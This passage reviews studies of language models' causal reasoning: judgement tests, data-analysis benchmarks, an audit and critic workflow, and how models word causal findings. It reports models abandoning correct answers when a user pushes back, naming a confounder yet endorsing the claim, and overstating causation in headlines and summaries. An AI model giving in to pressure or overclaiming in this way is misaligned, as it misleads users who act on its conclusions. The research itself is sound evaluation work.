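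The one-word format probably made the falls larger. With only two possible verdicts, doubting one amounts to suggesting the other, and the model had no room to explain why it stood by its answer. Chang and Geng found much smaller falls in accuracy on a different set of 1,000 cases, between 4 and 9 percentage points across five models, even though the user there asserted a specific wrong claim with authority. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 99.4% to 95.4%. Because the cases and the wording both differed, the 69-point fall applies to one particular prompt and is not a general measure of how often Claude gives in.

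### Which challenges correct mistakes

A user who suspects a mistake still needs some way to challenge it. Chang and Geng asked each model "Are you sure?" about the answers it had got wrong in the set of 1,360 cases. GPT-3.5, Llama and Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected about nine in ten of their mistakes, but GPT-4 Turbo corrected 31% and GPT-5.2 corrected 24%.

The two models that tended to stick to their answers did much better when the challenge named the actual flaw, such as a particular confounder. GPT-4 Turbo then corrected 90% of its mistakes and GPT-5.2 corrected 78%. But that challenge also revealed that the model's answer was wrong, and the objection came from the answer key, which a real user wouldn't have.

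In a fairer comparison, another model wrote the objection without seeing the answer key. GPT-4 Turbo corrected 64% of its 170 mistakes after reading the objection, compared with 53% after being asked "Are you sure?" In the earlier run, it had corrected only 31% of its mistakes after the same question, so comparisons between runs mean little.

In the same comparison, the written objections never turned a right answer into a wrong one in a sample of 50, whereas "Are you sure?" did so in about 8% of cases. This is weak evidence that the objections do no harm, because the right answer in these cases is always no, and an objection about confounding is unlikely to change a no to a yes. The danger is that it would change a correct yes to a no, for example about the company's lottery, and this experiment couldn't detect that.

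### Naming a flaw and acting on it

Geng and colleagues also scored explanations separately from final answers, using 1,000 intervention cases and five models. The models named the flaw in 77% to 91% of cases. But in roughly half of all cases, a model named the flaw and then gave a final answer that the researchers scored as not reflecting it. Only 26% to 42% of replies got both the explanation and the final answer right.

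One example is the finding that countries where people eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates. GPT-4o acknowledged that national wealth drives both, but still concluded that the evidence "weakly supports a positive relationship". A reader could easily take that as support for eating chocolate.

Geng and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to act on its own diagnosis in 55% of the 1,000 cases. This overall figure is hard to reconcile with the companion study, in which Chang and Geng report that the same model gave the correct verdict in 99.4% of a set with the same name and size, or all but about six cases. The runs may have used different prompts or cases, or the scoring may have penalized replies that rejected the claim but had a loosely worded conclusion.

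The chocolate example fits the explanation about wording, because "a positive relationship" could mean only an association. The result may therefore reflect muddled conclusions more than models accepting claims they have just shown to be unsound. Muddled conclusions are still a problem for users who read only the last line.

### Hedging about what would have happened

The answer to a counterfactual case can be valid, invalid or "conditional", which means that it depends on something the scenario leaves out. In one case, the question is whether the Portland basketball team would have won six championships if it had drafted Michael Jordan, as Chicago did. The right answer is conditional, because Portland's players, coaches and injuries were different from Chicago's.

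Chang reports that GPT-5.2 answered "conditional" in 92% of 100 cases and describes this as paralysis under uncertainty. But a table of errors in both papers puts GPT-5.2's over-hedging at only 15%.

The gap arises partly because the 92% includes all conditional answers, even correct ones, while the 15% is meant to include only excessive ones. But the definitions can't explain all of it. If 92% of the answers were conditional, at most 8% were definite, yet the error table attributes 15.5% of GPT-5.2's results to overly binary judgments and invented mechanisms, which the scoring rules treat as definite answers. The 92% and the table's figures probably describe different sets of cases. The table lists 59.5% of GPT-5.2's answers as correct, which is impossible with 100 cases, and Geng and colleagues list 200 for this test. Neither the 92% nor the 15% is a safe estimate of how often GPT-5.2 over-hedged.

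The answer key adds to the doubt. In one case, Alice presses a button and a light turns on, and the question is whether the light would have stayed off if she hadn't pressed it. The key's answer is "conditional", because the button may not be the only cause. In another case, Bob presses a red button and a machine beeps. GPT-5.2 answered "conditional" for the same reason, but the key counts this as over-hedging. Without a rule that distinguishes the two cases, a model can't determine how much caution the test requires.

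### Recursive Causal Audit

If a model names a confounder and endorses the claim anyway, a second reader could catch the contradiction without knowing the right answer. Chang's Recursive Causal Audit automates this check.

1. The model gives a verdict and a short justification.
2. A second model, the judge, reads the reply without seeing the answer key. It checks that the required parts are present, that they don't contradict each other and that the verdict follows from the reasoning. If the user has pushed for an answer, it also checks that the reply doesn't rest solely on the user's opinion.
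3. If the reply passes, it stands. If it fails, the model tries again with the judge's criticism in front of it and an instruction to be highly skeptical and ignore the user's hints. It must now also list the variables, sketch what causes what and state its main assumption.
4. After three failures, the model must add what evidence would change its verdict and what has to stay fixed when the supposed cause changes.
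5. After a limited number of attempts, set at five, the system returns the one with the least serious criticism.

In the golf-ball case, the judge would fail the reply "experience explains the scores, so the claim is valid". It could pass the reply "nothing else differs between the golfers, so the claim is valid", because that reasoning is consistent, though wrong. Chang intends this, since the audit is meant to catch answers that depart from the model's own reasoning, not to supply missing knowledge. GPT-3.5 often failed to produce a coherent derivation however many times it tried.

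Chang reports the gains on causal cases only as points on a chart, which shows GPT-5.2 giving fewer conditional answers and doing better on both sound and unsound claims. The detailed figures are for school mathematics. On 500 problems, some with a wrong hint, GPT-5.1 followed the wrong hint 8% to 11% of the time with other methods and never with the audit. The audit raised its accuracy from about 85% to 90.5%, but with it GPT-5.1 accepted only 88% of correct hints, compared with all of them under the other methods.

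These gains are less stable than they look. In the same table, the rate at which audited GPT-3.5 followed wrong hints is 0% in one row and between 24% and 32% in others. On 100 harder problems, using GPT-5.1 as both model and judge raised accuracy only from 76% to 79%, which could be chance, and accuracy was higher with a weaker judge, at 87%. Chang also didn't test the parts of the audit separately, so the instruction to be skeptical might account for much of the improvement. On causal questions, that instruction could make a model like Haiku reject sound claims even more often.

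Mathematics is also a favorable setting, because a consistent derivation from the facts in a school problem usually leads to the right answer. A causal argument can be consistent and still be wrong because the scenario left something out, such as an enthusiastic administrator's influence on the outcome.

### Newer models and requests for advice

Newer models have replaced all of those described so far. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, June 2026) tested four later models: GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. These have since been replaced too, so the results may not hold for the leading models of December 2026.

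Okumura wrote six scenarios in which companies that use AI do better, such as by having 15% lower labor costs, but the evidence can't establish that AI is the reason. One prompt asked for an academic examination "from the perspective of causal relationships". Another presented the same figures and asked for advice on a management decision. A reply counted as cautious if it named a specific alternative explanation, such as a confounder or reverse causation.

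Depending on the model, 92% to 100% of replies were cautious in the academic version, but only 7% to 18% were in the advice version. When asked to reconsider from the perspective of causal relationships, the models added a specific caution to 71% to 100% of the replies that had lacked one. They could identify the problem, but mostly didn't mention it to someone who wanted a plan.

The academic prompt and the follow-up both used the word "causal", which made it easy for the models to infer what the grader was looking for. All the prompts were in Japanese. Claude Opus 4.7 graded every reply, including its own, and Okumura checked 50 of its grades and agreed with 90%. All six claims were unsound, so a model that raised the same doubts about a randomized trial would have scored just as well.

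Leaving out the caution would do no harm in a reply about the manager's $2,000 reminder, but it could be expensive in one about the $50,000 training program.

The wording of the request seems to matter a great deal. Of the 35 cautious replies to requests for advice, 34 came from one scenario, in which the user asked how to judge whether to adopt AI. In the other scenarios, users asked for help with a proposal or a rollout, and only one of 200 replies was cautious. Since users asked an open question in only one scenario, its subject could explain the difference instead of its wording. Still, the manager loses nothing by asking "How should we judge whether the feature works?" before asking for a plan to promote it.

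## Data-analysis tests: choosing and carrying out a causal analysis

In the judgement tests, models read a short scenario and judge a claim. When a user uploads a spreadsheet, the assistant also has to decide what to compare, do the calculations and explain the result. If the final figure is wrong, the figure alone doesn't show which of these steps failed.

### Questions with fewer and fewer hints

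*Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CausalPitfalls, a test built around 15 challenges, such as Simpson's paradox, selection on a collider and confounding of a mediator. Each challenge has five simulated datasets of more than 500 cases, 75 datasets in all. Du and colleagues wrote the equations that generated the data, so they know the true effects.

Each challenge also has five wordings. For Simpson's paradox, the most guided wording names the confounder, tells the model to adjust for it, and asks for adjusted rates with 95% confidence intervals, a recommendation, and a statement on whether the paradox is present. The middle wording only tells the model to account for relevant confounders and report uncertainty. The least guided wording asks whether the treatment affects the outcome "without additional hints", which is closest to how a manager would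 ask.

Ten models answered each question twice, once from raw data pasted into the prompt and once by writing code that the researchers ran. GPT-4o graded the replies against a rubric. OpenAI's o4-mini earned the largest share of the available points overall.

| Wording | Data in the prompt | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Very easy (most guided) | 60.7% | 56.7% |
| Easy | 54.1% | 49.7% |
| Medium | 48.1% | 49.4% |
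| Hard | 30.7% | 34.3% |
| Very hard (least guided) | 17.8% | 32.8% |

The fall from 60.7% to 17.8% probably overstates how often o4-mini missed the trap. For questions about the size of an effect, full credit requires a stated estimand, a measure of uncertainty, at least one diagnostic check and a discussion of limitations. The least guided wording includes no request for these, so a model that adjusted correctly but answered briefly would still lose points. A limit of 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words) also left little room for them. Still, managers rarely know that they should ask for a diagnostic check, so it matters what a model includes without being asked.

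Code helped most where the difficulty was arithmetic. On Simpson's paradox, it raised o4-mini's score from 47% to 76% and GPT-4.1's from 26% to 62%. Splitting 500 rows into subgroups takes one line of code but is very hard to do by reading them. But on confounding of a mediator, code lowered o4-mini's score from 83% to 68%. Averaged over all the challenges, code added 12 points for GPT-4.1 but only two for o4-mini, and it lowered the score of the small model Mistral 7B from 14% to 8%. Much of Mistral's loss came from programs that crashed, and with one chance to fix its code, it reached 18%.

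Most of these models date from 2024 and 2025. Current assistants routinely rerun code that fails, so the crashes matter less now than the trouble these models had without hints.

### A drink's name and a gap due to chance

Du and colleagues also tested whether a brand name could outweigh the data. They simulated 200 people for each of two drinks, one that improved health and one that harmed it. Lifestyle and health awareness affected both how much people drank and how healthy they were. They then gave three models each dataset under two brand names and asked whether the drink was beneficial or harmful.

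| Name | True effect | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthPlus | Beneficial | Beneficial | Beneficial | Beneficial |
| UltraSugar | Beneficial | Harmful | Harmful | Beneficial |
| HealthPlus | Harmful | Beneficial | Beneficial | Beneficial |
| UltraSugar | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful | Beneficial |

GPT-4o's and Gemini's answers followed the name in all four cases. Claude's answers didn't depend on the name, but it called every drink beneficial, so they apparently didn't depend on the data either. All three models were right in two of the four cases, which is the average expected from random guessing. With one answer per case, the experiment shows that this error can happen but not how often it does.

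Reaching the same conclusion when the data reversed was a mistake, although it is reasonable to suspect a drink called UltraSugar before seeing any data. A user can check whether names are affecting the answer by renaming columns. For example, if the manager's file calls the feature "Retention Booster", the manager can rename it "Feature A" and ask again in a new conversation. A different conclusion would suggest that the name influenced at least one of the answers.

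Another test used real data on how many men and women applied for and won research grants in each discipline in the Netherlands. The models had to say whether the figures showed bias in favor of men, and every model that Du and colleagues tested got this wrong. The models either attributed the raw gap in success rates to gender or invoked Simpson's paradox, which would require women to apply disproportionately to the more competitive disciplines. They did not. Men had higher success rates in some disciplines and women in others, and the differences were about as large as chance would produce. The difference in medical sciences was statistically significant in a standard test, but one such result isn't surprising when an analyst tests many disciplines.

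The models may have been repeating something they had read, since the figures come from a 2015 journal article, *Gender contributes to personal research funding success in the Netherlands*. The figures also don't show that the committees were unbiased, because a modest bias could produce the same gap. A good answer would have been that the gap is compatible with chance and doesn't need a special explanation.

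A model could make the same mistake with the manager's table by attributing the one-point gap among firms of the same size to enthusiastic administrators, when the gap could be due to chance.

### Scoring the design and the estimate separately

Data from published studies are usually less tidy than simulated data. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) contains 174 questions on 139 datasets from 73 political science papers and three textbooks. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 received each question with a data file and a description of the variables. It could run code and had to return both a research design and an estimate with a standard error.

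The design counts as fully correct only if every element matches the answer key, including the strategy, the estimand, the treatment, the outcome, an adequate set of controls, and details such as the cutoff in a regression discontinuity.

| Strategy in the answer key | Questions | Right strategy | Every element right | Median error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | 67 | 63 | 40 | 9.7% |
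| Regression discontinuity | 44 | 42 | 5 | 21% |
| Adjustment for recorded confounders | 40 | 16 | 12 | 4% |
| Instrumental variable | 22 | 19 | 8 | 50.1% |
| Randomized trial | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| All | 174 | 141 (81%) | 66 (38%) | 13.5% |

GPT-5.3 got the whole design right in only 38% of cases, but 83% of its estimates fell inside the 95% confidence interval around the reference estimate. It found a significant effect in the opposite direction from a significant reference result in only two cases.

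One reason for the mismatch is that some design errors don't change the estimate. In 28 of the regression discontinuity questions, the model chose the right strategy but called the result a "local average treatment effect", where the answer key has "conditional average treatment effect". The first term strictly means the effect among cases whose treatment an instrument changes, but many economists also use it for the effect at a cutoff, so the disagreement is mostly about labels. Another reason is that some reference intervals are wide enough to include poor estimates.

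Other errors are more serious. Of the 108 incorrect designs, 42 lacked necessary controls and 10 included variables that the treatment could have affected. In *CauSciBench*, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues similarly found that, on real studies, four OpenAI models identified the outcome correctly more than nine times in ten but the controls only about half the time. GPT-5-mini scored 54 out of 100 for its choice of method on real studies, compared with 82 on textbook examples, so success with textbook data is a poor guide to how a model will handle a company's records.

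Sawarni and colleagues accept that a question may have several defensible designs, although their answer key allows only one. Readers also can't tell from the scores whether a model that chose the wrong design would have succeeded with the right one. *CausalVerify* (2026) describes a test for this. The model commits to a design before it sees any data, and the testers then replace that design with the reference design. If the model gets the right estimate only after the replacement, the error came from its choice of design.

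### The sister in the data

GPT-5.3 made one of its errors on a study of whether growing up with sisters changes men's views about gender roles. The data record each man's attitudes, how many siblings he has and what share of them are sisters. GPT-5.3 chose adjustment, comparing men with different shares of sisters.

Parents decide how many children to have, and those who want another son may keep trying after several daughters. Men with many sisters may therefore have had more traditional parents. The comparison would then mix the sisters' influence with that of the parents, whose attitudes an analyst may be unable to measure.

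The study solved this by using another column in the file, which records whether the man's next-younger sibling is a sister. Parents choose whether to have another child, but the child's sex is close to random. The child's sex also affects the man's share of sisters, so it can serve as an instrument. Suppose sisters make up 70% of the siblings of men whose next sibling is a girl, and 30% for men whose next sibling is a boy. Suppose also the first group scores two points higher on a scale of traditional attitudes. A difference of 0.4 in the share of sisters then corresponds to a two-point difference in score, so moving from no sisters to all sisters would add 2 ÷ 0.4 = 5 points.

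This calculation assumes that the next-younger sibling matters only through the overall share of sisters. That could be false, since a man may be closer to the sibling next to him in age. But GPT-5.3 listed no instrument, although the column was in the data, and it didn't raise this objection. An assistant could avoid this mistake by asking whether chance decided any part of each variable.

### Whether the home-visit data come from a randomized trial

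GPT-5.3's most common error in choosing a strategy was to treat a dataset as a randomized trial when the strategy in the answer key was adjustment. All 24 of these errors involve data from the Infant Health and Development Program (IHDP) and a question about how specialist home visits affect children's cognitive scores. The dataset description lists 25 baseline characteristics, such as birth weight and the mother's education, but doesn't describe the visits as randomly assigned. The question contains the word "assignment", which Sawarni and colleagues think caused the error.

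The program was a randomized trial that began in 1985. *Benchmarking Observational Studies with Experimental Data under Right-Censoring* (2024) gives its sample as 985 premature infants. In 2011 the statistician Jennifer Hill turned the data into an exercise for comparing statistical methods. She removed the treated children whose mothers were not white and kept the whole control group. According to *Doing Great at Estimating CATE?* (2021), this left 139 treated children and 608 controls, so she had removed about 240 treated children. *Matching on What Matters* (2019) notes that the removed children were clearly not a random subset. Hill also replaced the real test scores with simulated ones so that analysts could compare their estimates with a known effect.

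The altered data are therefore no longer a trial, and GPT-5.3 was wrong to leave its list of controls empty. As *Matching Using Sufficient Dimension Reduction for Heterogeneity Causal Effect Estimation* (2023) explains, the simulated scores depend only on the treatment and recorded characteristics, so adjusting for those characteristics is enough. GPT-5.3 could have checked for a problem by comparing these characteristics between treated and untreated children. Adjusting was also the safer choice if it was unclear whether treatment was randomized. Adjusting for characteristics measured before treatment does little harm in a real trial of this size, while omitting them from a nonrandom comparison can do a lot.

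Much of what people write about these data describes the original trial. The documentation of CausalForge, a software library, introduces IHDP as "a randomized controlled study" before presenting it as a dataset for testing methods. A model that recognized the variables could therefore easily have recalled the trial but not the later changes.

The mark is a fair judgement of the analysis, but the 24 cases repeat one mistake. GPT-5.3 chose the right strategy in all 16 other adjustment questions, so this test doesn't show that it usually mistakes observational data for trials. Without the IHDP cases, its overall score for strategy would rise from 81% to 94%, and its score for complete designs from 38% to 44%. Acharya and colleagues word a question about the same program more plainly, asking for "the effect of home visit of doctors on cognitive scores of infants". Running both wordings would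 show whether the word "assignment" caused the mistake.

### A fixed procedure for the same model

If a model tends to skip a check, its developers can build the check into the software around it. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (Chou, Alexandre and colleagues, 2026) describes oci-agent, a system of this kind at Netflix.

1. A person writes a plan that names the treatment, the outcome and the possible confounders.
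2. The model fills in a prepared notebook, which estimates the effect with tested statistical code.
3. The notebook checks balance, meaning whether the groups are similar on the recorded characteristics after weighting. It also checks overlap, and the model can drop cases that were almost certain to be in one group.
4. The model then takes the role of a critic, which reviews the checks and reports any problems.
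5. The person inspects the notebook and the critic's report, and decides whether to trust the result.

One of Netflix's questions, whether a new type of entertainment kept subscribers from leaving, closely resembles the manager's. Claude Sonnet 4.6, working from the plan alone, ran a reasonable regression and wrote a polished report. With oci-agent, the same model produced an estimate only a quarter as large. The critic had detected that most members had almost no chance of trying the new entertainment, so there were few non-adopters comparable to the early adopters.

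There was no experiment to show which estimate was closer to the truth. Dropping members who were almost certain to try the offering, or almost certain not to, also changes the estimand to the effect among the remaining members. The smaller estimate could therefore reflect less bias, a different group of people, or both. Chou and colleagues instruct the critic to state this limitation.

Tests with known answers are more informative. On ten simulated datasets, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 had only the plan, a small sample and the location of the full file, it produced figures unrelated to the true effect. With the full procedure, it recovered the true effect in nine of ten. Three intermediate versions, in which the model saw all the data or wrote its own code, were less accurate than the full procedure.

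Chou and colleagues also used LaLonde's job-training data, where the experimental estimate of the earnings gain was $1,794. Simply comparing trainees with people from one national survey gives a loss of $15,205, and using a second survey gives a loss of $8,498. Since a model might have memorized the experimental result, the researchers resampled the data, renamed the columns and shifted the true effect up or down. When the model could see the data, its estimates moved by about 80 cents for each dollar of shift, so it wasn't only repeating $1,794.

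With the full procedure, the median error was 52% for the first survey and 19% for the second. An error of 52% is large, but it amounts to about $930 on a true effect of $1,794, whereas the simple comparison is off by about $17,000. When the model wrote its own code, the error did not reliably stay below 100%, even if the prompt told it to use double machine learning, the flexible method from the Facebook advertising study. The tested code and built-in checks helped more than telling the model to use a sophisticated method.

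The critic's refusals may be just as valuable, because a manager who received only the estimate would miss the warning. For the first survey, the critic withheld approval in 19 of 20 runs because so few respondents resembled the trainees. Across 231 simulated datasets, the 192 estimates it approved were more accurate than the 39 it rejected.

A person still has to list the confounders in this procedure, so these tests don't show that the model can choose them, a step GPT-5.3 often got wrong. Checks of balance and overlap can't reveal a confounder that nobody recorded, such as an administrator's enthusiasm. *Open Tabular Insight Extraction* (2026), a review of systems that analyze tables, recommends that these systems test the assumptions they can and present the others to the user.

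*Causal AI Scientist* describes an agent that automates more of the design. The agent uses a decision tree to choose a method, then tests the method's assumptions and can switch to another. It had the best average performance on CauSciBench, although some models did well with other prompts.

Design also remains a problem when models can collect their own evidence. In *Causal Discovery Bench* (November 2026), 13 models had to find the direct causes of an outcome in a simulated world, with a budget for buying observations and experiments. The researchers traced 94% of the errors in linear worlds to the design of the experiments. In 80% of the linear cases where the observational data were sufficient, the models failed to construct an estimate from them. The simulated world has no hidden variables, so real data could be harder.

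### Whether background knowledge can replace data

A user may have no data and ask the model to answer from its training. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović et al., 2025) tested whether models can accurately report basic statistics about the United States, using 169 tasks drawn from ten national datasets on subjects such as health, income and crime. In one task, the model must give the probability that a person of a given age has ever used marijuana. A score of 0 means that the answers are no better than an uninformed guess, and 100 means that they are statistically indistinguishable from the survey data.

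When asked directly for probabilities, the best open-weight models averaged 41 on tasks with one personal characteristic and 33 on tasks with two to five. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did better than the open models on a selection of the harder tasks. But a rule that gives everyone the national average, so that a 25-year-old and a 75-year-old have the same risk of diabetes, scores 46 on those tasks. If the scale were reset so that this rule scored 0, every model would score close to 0. With web search, GPT-4.1 again scored 0 on all 11 tasks where it had scored 0 before.

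Adjustment combines causal assumptions with the outcome rates in each group. Plečko and colleagues conclude from the causal hierarchy theorem that a model with the wrong rates has no guarantee of getting the right effect, even if its assumptions are correct. This is a good reason to distrust an effect size that a model has worked out from remembered statistics.

However, the argument doesn't cover the experimental results in training text, because a model can correctly report what a trial found without knowing any population rates. When the user provides a table, the rates come from the table, and the model needs background knowledge mainly for the assumptions.

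Some early studies suggested that models could supply those assumptions almost perfectly. In these studies, models drew causal graphs from variable names, and researchers compared the results with well-known published graphs. Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025) argue in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* that the models had memorized many of the answers. GPT-4 listed all the variables in a small graph called Cancer when given only its name. It also reproduced every link in Cancer and two other small graphs when given each graph's variables.

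Naming a dataset's variables is stronger evidence of recall than naming its links, because a model could guess a link from smoking to cancer but could not deduce the exact list of variables from the dataset's name. Recall was much weaker for larger graphs. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* reports a similar check on newer models, in which four of five larger open-weight models named all seven variables of one well-known graph, and none of seven smaller ones did.

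Srivastava and colleagues avoided the problem by using graphs from papers published after the models' training data ended. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which falls when a model misses real links or adds false ones and equals 1 for a perfect graph. A common method of drawing graphs with a language model scored 0.93 on Asia, an old medical graph, but 0.54 on a new, similarly sized graph of Alzheimer's disease.

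Memorization probably explains only part of that difference. The five experts behind the Alzheimer's graph disagreed substantially, and the final version kept any link that at least two of them supported. A model could therefore lose points for omitting a link that three of the five did not support. *Stress-Testing the Robustness of LLM-Based Causal Inference* (2026) found that models also tend to add too many links.

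Combining the two sources worked better than using either alone. When Srivastava and colleagues gave the model's graph as a starting point to an algorithm that tests for associations in data, the score on the Alzheimer's graph rose to 0.67. The manager could similarly ask the model which traits might affect both feature use and departures, then look for those associations in the company's records.

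## Studies of wording: how models phrase causal findings and how readers take them

Unlike the manager, who supplied a table, many users ask causal questions without any data. They have little to check a reply against, so the model's wording matters a lot, for example whether it writes that coffee "prevents" a disease or that coffee drinkers get the disease less often.

### What people ask

*Quriosity* (Ceraolo, Kharlapenko and colleagues, 2024), earlier called CausalQuest, is a collection of 13,500 English questions that people had asked for their own purposes. A third came from Google and Bing searches, a third from the question-and-answer site Quora, and a third from conversations with ChatGPT and related models. GPT-4 classed 42% of the questions as causal, including 22% of those from searches, 46% of those from chatbots and 59% of those from Quora.

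These shares depend on a broad definition of "causal", which covers about three quarters of the "how" questions and 60% of the computer-related ones. The computer-related questions include "Why are the signals generated by my code incorrect?", and someone who asks that wants a bug fixed. Computing accounts for 45% of the chatbot questions and health for less than 3%, so the 46% figure doesn't mean that nearly half of chatbot users need to hear about confounders.

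Questions that come with a dataset are probably rare, but this collection can't show how rare. Ceraolo and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to condense every question of more than 30 words to its main idea, which would have reduced the manager's message to something like "Does our new feature keep customers?" They also kept only the first question of each conversation, so the collection misses any figures a user pasted in later. The conversations are from 2024 or earlier, and people may use chatbots differently now.

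A much larger set comes from *The Emergence of Causal Curiosity from Prior Causal Belief Networks* (2026), which starts from 732,752 Reddit titles from 2023 that contain the word "why". A language model classed about 91% of them as genuine requests for an explanation. But the posters were asking other people, not a language model, and a search for "why" misses most causal questions, including the manager's "Does the feature keep them?" In Quriosity, "why" introduces only 635 of the 5,701 causal questions.

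### Headlines about spurious correlations

In *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2024), three models wrote news headlines for 100 abstracts about spurious correlations, which are statistical associations with no plausible causal link. One abstract was about the correlation between the number of Will Smith films and electricity generation in Kosovo. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a causal headline for 34% of the abstracts and GPT-4o mini for 35%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so least often. All three wrote more causal headlines when the user wrongly described the finding as causal.

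In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with 1,000 abstracts. They told the models to write either as a journalist or as a senior researcher announcing their own findings.

| Model | Causal headlines as a journalist | Causal headlines as a researcher |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 35.4% | 30.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 28.9% | 30.9% |
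| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 12.9% |

Some of the abstracts used causal wording, and others warned that correlation does not imply causation. The warning had little effect on the headlines the models wrote. In the role of a journalist, Claude wrote purely correlational headlines for 84% of the abstracts with neither, 72% of those with causal wording, and 86% of those with the warning. GPT-4o mini wrote more causal headlines after the warning than after causal wording, but the difference was about two percentage points and may well be due to chance.

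The headline rates are a poor guide to how these models would answer the manager. The journalist prompt in the first study asked for something "catchy and engaging", and the topics were absurd. Few readers would take "Balloon Boy Meme Blows Up Fiji's Wind Power" as a claim about cause and effect. A model could also have got a perfect score by writing "linked to" every time, just as it could by always answering no in the judgement tests where no is always the right answer.

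The scoring was also strict. A headline about a name that "might be affecting" a share price counted as causal, whereas other researchers treat "might" as suitably cautious.

### How often human writers do the same

Carro and colleagues compare their results with an earlier finding that 22% of human-written press releases exaggerated a correlation into a causal claim. Claude exaggerated less often than that, and the other two models more often. The comparison is loose because the press officers were writing about real research.

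Researchers themselves often describe observational findings in causal words. Wang and Yu (2025), in *Causal Interpretations in Observational Studies*, ran a trained classifier over the conclusions of 81,132 abstracts of observational studies and found a causal claim in 31.0%. They counted only direct claims such as "reduces" and grouped "may reduce" with the correlational ones. The share would be about 24% if they had included the roughly 23,000 conclusions they set aside because they made neither kind of claim.

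Wang and Yu found that wording varied with factors other than the evidence. After adjustment for topic, study design and journal, experienced authors and larger teams used causal language less often. The odds of a causal claim were about a quarter lower for American authors than for the comparison group, which was mostly international teams, and about a third higher for Italian authors. Some of this could still reflect differences in study quality, which the adjustment doesn't capture. Wang and Yu didn't assess whether the evidence justified each claim, and researchers dispute whether observational studies can ever justify causal language.

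A smaller study, cited by Loftus, did compare wording with evidence. Expert reviewers examined the 50 health studies shared most on social media in 2015 and media articles about them. They judged the causal language too strong in 34% of the studies and 48% of the articles. A model trained on such texts would have learned to overclaim from the people who wrote them.

### A drug that makes no difference

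*Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) used a standard task from psychology to test whether models can recognize a lack of effect in patient data. Each of 1,000 invented scenarios lists between 20 and 100 patients, noting whether each took a drug and whether each recovered. Recovery is equally common with and without the drug. The model rates the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100 and may reply only with a number.

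| Model | Average rating | Ratings of exactly 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 75.7 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.5 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 | 20.5% |

The scale labels 50 as "quite effective", so GPT-4o mini typically rated a drug with no visible benefit as working well.

Carro and colleagues treat every rating above 0 as an illusion, which seems too harsh. Suppose ten patients take the drug, ten don't, and half of each group recovers. With so few patients, the data are compatible with a drug that raises the recovery rate by 40 percentage points. A sensible reply would be "no sign of a benefit, but too few patients to tell", but the format doesn't allow it. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that models may also avoid the ends of a scale. These objections could account for many of Gemini's ratings, but hardly for an average of 76.

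The models gave slightly higher ratings to invented and unnamed drugs than to real treatments. The high ratings therefore can't be mainly due to the scenarios that used real treatments, such as paracetamol for fever, where a high rating would be reasonable whatever the records showed.

The task included no drug that worked, so we can't tell whether the models ignored the records or rated every drug highly but would have rated an effective one even higher.

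### Newer models and suspicious timing

A more recent experiment, reported in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026), does vary the evidence. In it, 100 people and nine models rated how strongly certain events were connected, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 means "uncertain". In one scenario, a coworker's emails surge before a promotion decision. In the other, business owners visit the same place before prices go up.

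People gave an average rating of 4.34, and GPT-5.2 gave 6.24. When Mai and colleagues reversed the order of events, so that the decisions came first, GPT-5.2's rating fell to 2.55. When they added records showing that the coworker had influenced the promotion committee and that the owners had agreed on the increases, it rose to 6.98. GPT-5.2's ratings changed with the evidence, but it rated suspicious timing almost as highly as direct proof.

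It's debatable whether 6.24 is a mistake. Mai and colleagues take 4 as the correct answer, but a burst of emails just before a decision is some evidence of a connection, and people also rated it above 4. Still, newer models' ratings were no closer to people's than older models' ratings were. GPT-3.5 averaged 4.44, and Llama 4 Scout averaged 6.46. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered their average rating from 24% above the human average to 11% above it.

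GPT-5.2 is no longer a leading model, and these are stories about single events rather than data. But users also bring such stories to assistants. If the manager wrote that a big customer cancelled the week after a price increase, an assistant with this tendency might be too quick to blame the increase.

### Summaries that widen the claim

People also ask models to summarize studies. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for three changes that broaden a conclusion: dropping the limits on whom it applies to, moving from the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into a recommendation.

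Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a broad conclusion of this kind. The table shows how many summaries had one, first for a simple request and then for a request with an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made three of these four models more likely to draw broad conclusions. Across all the abstract summaries, it raised the odds of a broad conclusion by a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 3.3). Peters and Chin-Yee tried only one wording of this request, so a more specific instruction might work better, such as telling the model to state whether researchers assigned the treatment at random.

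They also compared model summaries of 100 full articles with summaries that experts wrote for the newsletter NEJM Journal Watch. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries (3.06 to 7.70). The experts were writing for doctors, while the models' prompts didn't specify an audience, which may explain part of the gap.

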